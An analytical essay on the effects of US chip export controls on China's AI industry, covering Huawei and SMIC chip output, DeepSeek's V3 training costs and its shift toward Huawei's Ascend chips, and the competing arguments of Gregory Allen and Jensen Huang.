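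The chip shortage shows in the size of China's data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. Epoch AI attributes the difference to chips, because China has abundant energy but Huawei makes far fewer processors than Nvidia.

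Chinese companies had been filling part of the gap by renting computing power abroad, until a US rule restricted that too in November 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said losing this access could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he told investors, according to Kok and colleagues. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for new data centres. Bankers also stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

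Smaller AI companies have more to lose because they own few data centres and may have to rent from their competitors. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

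Alibaba has its own chip designer, T-Head, which had 7 percent of the Chinese market in early 2026. Wu's remark suggests that Alibaba does not expect T-Head or Huawei to replace the lost computing power soon, because if it did, it would have less reason to build fewer data centres.

A shortage doesn't prove that the controls are holding Chinese production back. Nvidia has had more orders than chips for years without any controls on its suppliers, and SMIC's factories might be just as full without the controls. But SMIC, unlike Nvidia's supplier TSMC, can't buy whatever machines it needs to expand.

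High prices also help Huawei in the way Huang predicts. A company that can charge 60 percent more for the same chip has more to spend on the next one, even if it doesn't sell more chips. So the shortage could be limiting Chinese output now, while the higher prices could help fund more output later.

### What China might have done anyway

Allen presents some of the best evidence that American pressure sped China up, but doesn't think it did so overall. After the US banned sales to ZTE in 2018, Beijing changed its chip policy and Chinese executives began to talk about chips as a weakness. Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said China could not compete without its own chips and operating systems, however advanced its mobile payments were.

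YMTC began working to reduce its reliance on American technology before any significant controls applied to it. The 800-person effort included staff from its suppliers and led to several new partnerships with Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. Those equipment makers gained a demanding customer that might otherwise have kept buying American machines.

Huawei's behaviour changed more than YMTC's. Until 2020 TSMC could make its chips, so Huawei had little reason to use a Chinese factory where four out of five AI dies fail. The US then cut Huawei off from TSMC, which gave SMIC what is now its most important customer for advanced chips. Huawei has also started developing chipmaking equipment. It is investing $1.66 billion in a research centre in Shanghai and has a second one in Shenzhen, where it is trying to develop an alternative to ASML's EUV machines. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi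 Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028.

Huawei, a telecoms company, is very unlikely to have done all this if it could still order chips from Taiwan. The controls have therefore probably increased the number of AI dies that Chinese factories make for Huawei. They have also left Huawei with worse chips than TSMC would have made for it, and probably fewer of them. Whether this counts as a setback for China depends on whether a "Chinese chip" is one that a Chinese company designed or one that a Chinese factory made.

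The timing of other events counts against the idea that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. China's self-sufficiency targets date from 2015. SMIC began making 7 nm chips in July 2021, fifteen months before the October 2022 rules, so those rules can't have prompted it. Huawei launched an advanced phone processor in 2018, weeks after Apple's first 7 nm chip, and the Ascend 910 in 2019. Its progress was interrupted later, when it lost access to TSMC.

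Without the controls, SMIC might also have gone well beyond 7 nm by now. It reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, and CSIS's sources said that ASML was ready to ship such machines to China in early 2020. SMIC was planning to develop its EUV process with IMEC, a Belgian research centre. Allen thinks that Chinese chipmakers might now match or nearly match the world's best if the first Trump administration had not blocked those sales. This is speculation, but SMIC was trying to buy the equipment for more advanced chips, and the controls stopped it.

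Foreign suppliers also used to teach Chinese factories how to use their machines. According to Allen's industry sources, this help sometimes included contract research on advanced manufacturing processes before October 2022. Chinese firms have gained subsidies and engineers, but they lost a source of expertise when that help became illegal.

### Solar panels and electric cars

Allen supports his case with two industries in which China advanced quickly without US export controls. Chinese firms now dominate the production of solar cells and the machines that make them. In electric cars, more than 60 Chinese suppliers to Tesla's Shanghai factory joined the company's global supply chain, and many of the factory's early employees later moved to Chinese competitors. Both examples suggest that open trade can build up Chinese rivals too.

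Solar cells are a particularly close comparison, because the machines that make them are simpler relatives of chipmaking machines, and Naura is a leading Chinese maker of both. Allen argues that China has been more successful in solar mainly because chipmaking machines are harder to build, rather than because of export controls.

Within the chip industry, a 2024 Bernstein review similarly found that China was likely to beat its *Made in China 2025* targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen argues that here too, the difficulty of the work explains the pace of progress better than the controls do.

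This evidence refutes the claim that controls always speed China up, but it is much weaker evidence of what these particular controls did. Washington deliberately restricted the technologies that China found hardest to replace, so the most tightly controlled segments are also the most complex ones. Without the controls, China's slow progress in equipment could have been faster, the same, or even slower. Bernstein compared China's progress with targets that Beijing had set in 2015, which may have been easy in some segments and unrealistic in others.

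Solar panels and electric cars are also two of China's biggest industrial successes. A fair comparison would include industries where China had free access to foreign technology and still failed to catch up. AI chips before 2022 might be one of them, since Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia's products and mostly did.

### Could company data settle it?

Researchers could try to avoid these problems by comparing Chinese firms that the United States restricted with similar firms it didn't, before and after the restrictions. If the restricted firms improved faster afterward, that would support Huang's view.

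*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) provides a lot of data but not that comparison. Chen and Esposito searched all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China for scientific phrases that also appear in earlier research papers. The share of matching phrases that appeared in Chinese papers rose from 1 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2025, while the share in US papers fell from 32 percent to 17 percent. China's share passed the US share in 2021, and Chinese papers were also ahead in semiconductors by 2025.

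The trend began long before the controls. It also extends to companies that the chip rules don't target, such as the carmaker BYD and the power utility State Grid, so it looks more like the general growth of Chinese science than a response to the controls. Patents that draw on Chinese research also don't show how many working dies SMIC gets from a wafer.

A study comparing restricted firms with unrestricted ones would be hard to interpret even if it counted chips. Washington tends to restrict the most capable companies, which might have improved faster anyway. Restricted firms can also get help from unrestricted ones, as SMIC did when it bought spare American machines from SiEn and Pensun. Fear of future controls can also change how unrestricted firms behave. In 2019 YMTC would have counted as unrestricted, so its campaign against American technology would have made the controls' effect look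 smaller than it was.

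## What did DeepSeek's models show about the controls?

Two AI models that the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained on American chips led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. A week later, DeepSeek had the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a single day.

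DeepSeek had roughly matched the best American models of mid-2024, apparently with very little computing power. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, an Nvidia chip that the 2022 rules allowed because its links to other chips were slower. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the training cost $5.576 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with the 30.84 million hours Meta used on the better H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. If a Chinese lab could do that with a weaker chip and a tenth of the hours, it was natural to ask what the controls were achieving.

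### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The figure covers only the official training of V3. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and the experiments used to choose the model's design and data. Allen's March 2025 paper for CSIS wrongly says it also excludes post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to give useful answers. The error is small, since post-training accounts for only 5,000 hours of DeepSeek's total.

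The figure is also calculated as if DeepSeek could rent exactly the chips it needed, but its parent company, High-Flyer, had spent years buying them. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later estimated its total spending on AI servers at $1.63 billion.

DeepSeek may also have saved money by training on the output of American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had used its models this way. Allen finds the evidence strong, because early DeepSeek models often produced replies identifying themselves as ChatGPT. Some of those replies could have resulted from training on ChatGPT text that people had posted online.

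The 2.788 million hours are still believable, because *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and the amount of training text that the job should have taken about 2.5 million. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which work on each token (a word or part of a word). It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, but uses only 37 billion of them per token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion, 11 times as many as V3, and Meta needed 11 times as many hours to train it on a similar amount of text. Most of V3's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from this design, which Google researchers had published years before the controls.

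### Efficient models and Chinese chips

After R1, commentators often conflated the claim that a shortage of good chips made Chinese labs use Nvidia's more efficiently with the claim that it sped up the development of Chinese chips. V3 can support only the claim about efficiency, since DeepSeek trained it entirely on Nvidia chips. If anything, a lab that learns to get more out of the H800s it already owns has less need for Huawei's chips.

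Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that China's efficiency gains were a direct response to the controls. In a passage that CSIS quotes, Zhang wrote that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" China's innovation by limiting its access to advanced chips.

A month before V3, Gupta, Walker and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, made a related argument in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024). Their example was Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent said it had trained on H20s, which Nvidia could then legally sell to China. They found that the published training code used features that only Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support, which is consistent with Tencent's account but doesn't prove it. They concluded that better software was making hardware limits ineffective, and that tightening the limits further wouldn't stop China's progress.

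One estimate puts the H20 at three quarters of an H100's performance, but it has less than a third of the H100's raw processing power because Nvidia designed it to stay under the 2023 limits. This gap makes Tencent's result more impressive, but it also means Tencent would have needed more chips or more time.

V3's design does show the influence of the controls. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the H800's links run at 400 gigabytes a second, less than half the speed of the H100's. DeepSeek's engineers avoided a common way of splitting calculations between chips because it needs too much traffic over those links. They also arranged the work so that chips could exchange data while still computing, and sent each token to no more than four servers. Engineers with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this.

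There is also some evidence beyond DeepSeek. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on saving computing power, for example by compressing models. The paper presents this as an association. The timing alone can't show that the controls were responsible, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after them and gave labs everywhere a new reason to care about running costs.

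### Allen's replies

Allen agrees that DeepSeek worked on getting the most out of the H800 because that was its most attractive line of research, but he disagrees about what this implies.

Allen's first reply is that everyone was already trying to become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that, for a given amount of computing, better algorithms and model designs improve AI performance about threefold each year. High-Flyer had worked obsessively to make its computers faster before the controls, because its trading depended on speed. Allen therefore thinks V3 continued an existing trend and surprised people because it came from a Chinese lab.

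The comparison with Llama supports him, since V3's largest saving came from an idea that predates the controls. Zhang's argument applies better to the workarounds for slow links. But these workarounds mainly recovered performance that the H800 had lost, and DeepSeek would not have needed them with H100s.

Allen also says that DeepSeek's success largely reflects the flaws of the first controls, and he grants "some merit" to the claim that the controls failed to restrain Chinese AI. The Information reported that while H800s were legal, they were good enough that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. On Allen's account, V3 is evidence about those first controls, which Washington had already tightened by the time the model came out.

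This is a fair defence of the later controls, but it complicates both sides' arguments. If the H800 was nearly as good as the H100, DeepSeek was not very short of good chips, and scarcity explains less of its efficiency than Zhang suggests. For the same reason, the 2022 rules can't have held DeepSeek back much while H800s were on sale.

Allen also argues that DeepSeek might have gone further with more computing power. In early 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips, about a hundred times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek also had outages and stopped accepting new users after R1 became popular. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it more likely ran out of computing power.

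DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, which Allen attributes to their use of H800s.

V3 suggests that DeepSeek avoided much of any penalty from the H800's slower links. The Llama comparison implies that DeepSeek got about as much work from an hour on an H800 as Meta did from an hour on an H100. One reason is that DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is in theory twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. It could have done this on H100s too, and had faster links as well.

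### From CUDA to CANN

DeepSeek matters to Chinese chips mainly because of its programmers. Its engineers wrote some of the code that moves data between chips in PTX, an Nvidia instruction language one level below CUDA. That code is useless on Huawei's chips, but the skill needed to write it is rare and could help Huawei improve CANN. Allen warned in March 2025 that DeepSeek would threaten Nvidia much more if it devoted itself to Ascend.

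DeepSeek seemed some way from switching fully to Huawei's chips. It had found Huawei's Ascend chips unattractive for training, although the Ascend 910C reached about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running finished models. Allen told a House subcommittee in his testimony, *DeepSeek*, that moving all of the company's work from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's CANN would probably take several years.

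By late 2026 DeepSeek had moved part of its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. The download page for its V3 model had already listed Ascend among the chips that could run it, but through Huawei's own software. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of several of its programming tools (Shan and Patel, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026). On 1 December it released the code it uses to run its public service for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

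DeepSeek published performance figures for V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip (凤凰网, *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码*, 2026). The average request contained about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for a reply to begin was 277 milliseconds, and the text then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. These are good speeds, but the system had already processed and stored 97 percent of the input, so it had only about 2,800 new tokens to read per request. The figures show that Huawei's chips can support a fast commercial service, but not how the same model performs on Nvidia's.

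| Model | Released | Chips that trained it | Chips that can run it include |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Nvidia H800 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei Ascend |
| R1 | January 2025 | Nvidia, probably H800 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei Ascend |
| V4 | 2026 | Not established | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei Ascend |
| V4.1 Flash | 2026 | Not established | Nvidia and Huawei Ascend |

Some Chinese media claim that DeepSeek trained R1 on banned H100s. 快科技's *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026) reports that V4 also supports Ascend chips but doesn't say which chips DeepSeek trained it on. DeepSeek more likely used Nvidia's, since Chinese labs still mostly train on them.

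Ascend chips can do at least some training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models on a large Ascend system, adjusting all of their parameters. But post-training can be a small part of a model's training, and for V3 it took less than 0.2 percent of the chip-hours.

Other developers may find Ascend harder to use than DeepSeek does. DeepSeek has some of the world's best engineers to adapt its own models, while most companies have to rely on general tools like vLLM, a popular free program for running AI models. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed", but *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that the Ascend version of vLLM rewrites large parts of the original and still lacks some of the features that CUDA users have.

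### Why DeepSeek turned to Huawei

DeepSeek used to help Nvidia in the same way. The investor Kai-Fu Lee says Huang once visited the lab to ask its young engineers for technical advice, and they suggested changes to Nvidia's chip designs to deal with a bottleneck in moving data. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) places the visit around the time of V3. It also quotes a person close to DeepSeek who says working with Ascend and other domestic chips is one of the company's priorities for 2026.

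The controls are an important reason for the change. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek can't buy the computing it needs and Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove what its chips can do, so each supplies what the other lacks. But Beijing also wants Chinese labs to use Chinese chips, and it has held up H200s that Washington was willing to allow. DeepSeek might have come under pressure to support Huawei's Ascend chips even if it could still buy freely from Nvidia, though it would have had much less reason to assign its best engineers to the work.

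### Huang's warning

Huang now uses DeepSeek as a central example of how the controls could hurt the United States. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2026, he said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei's chips first. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models. If DeepSeek designed them to run best on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huang argued, customers in the Middle East and developing countries would have a reason to buy those chips too.

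His host objected that an open model can run on any company's chips, and pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) partly supports both views. Its engineers got a V4 model running on four MI250s, AMD chips from 2021, where it produced about 1,300 tokens a second for 64 simultaneous users. But they had to correct faults in the model's output and then do a lot of work to make it fast.

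So far, DeepSeek has launched its models on Huawei's chips alongside Nvidia's. The software that serves V4.1 Flash supports both, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务* (2026). Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, possibly by 2027. That would bring Huang's warning much closer to coming true.

### How the argument changed

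DeepSeek made it hard to argue that the controls could keep Chinese labs far behind. Allen himself wrote in March 2025 that even extremely aggressive controls were unlikely to give the United States a lead of more than a year or two. The Chinese lab Moonshot's release of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 caused the most intense AI panic since DeepSeek's, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Huang said there was "zero possibility" of China driving American AI companies out of business.

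Critics of the controls can fairly say that the 2022 rules did not stop a Chinese lab from building a model close to the best. Allen can answer that the lab used Nvidia chips that Washington had meant to keep out of China, and that its founder badly wanted more.

Since then the dispute has focused more on the computing needed to run models for millions of users. The bank Barclays predicted that this would account for 70 percent of demand for AI computing by 2026. The change suits Huawei, whose chips have been better at running models than at training them.

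DeepSeek's work on Ascend is better evidence for Huang's argument than V3 was, because it makes Chinese chips more useful and lets other programmers build on the code. But it doesn't help SMIC make more chips, and DeepSeek is among the buyers reportedly waiting more than a year for Huawei's latest ones.
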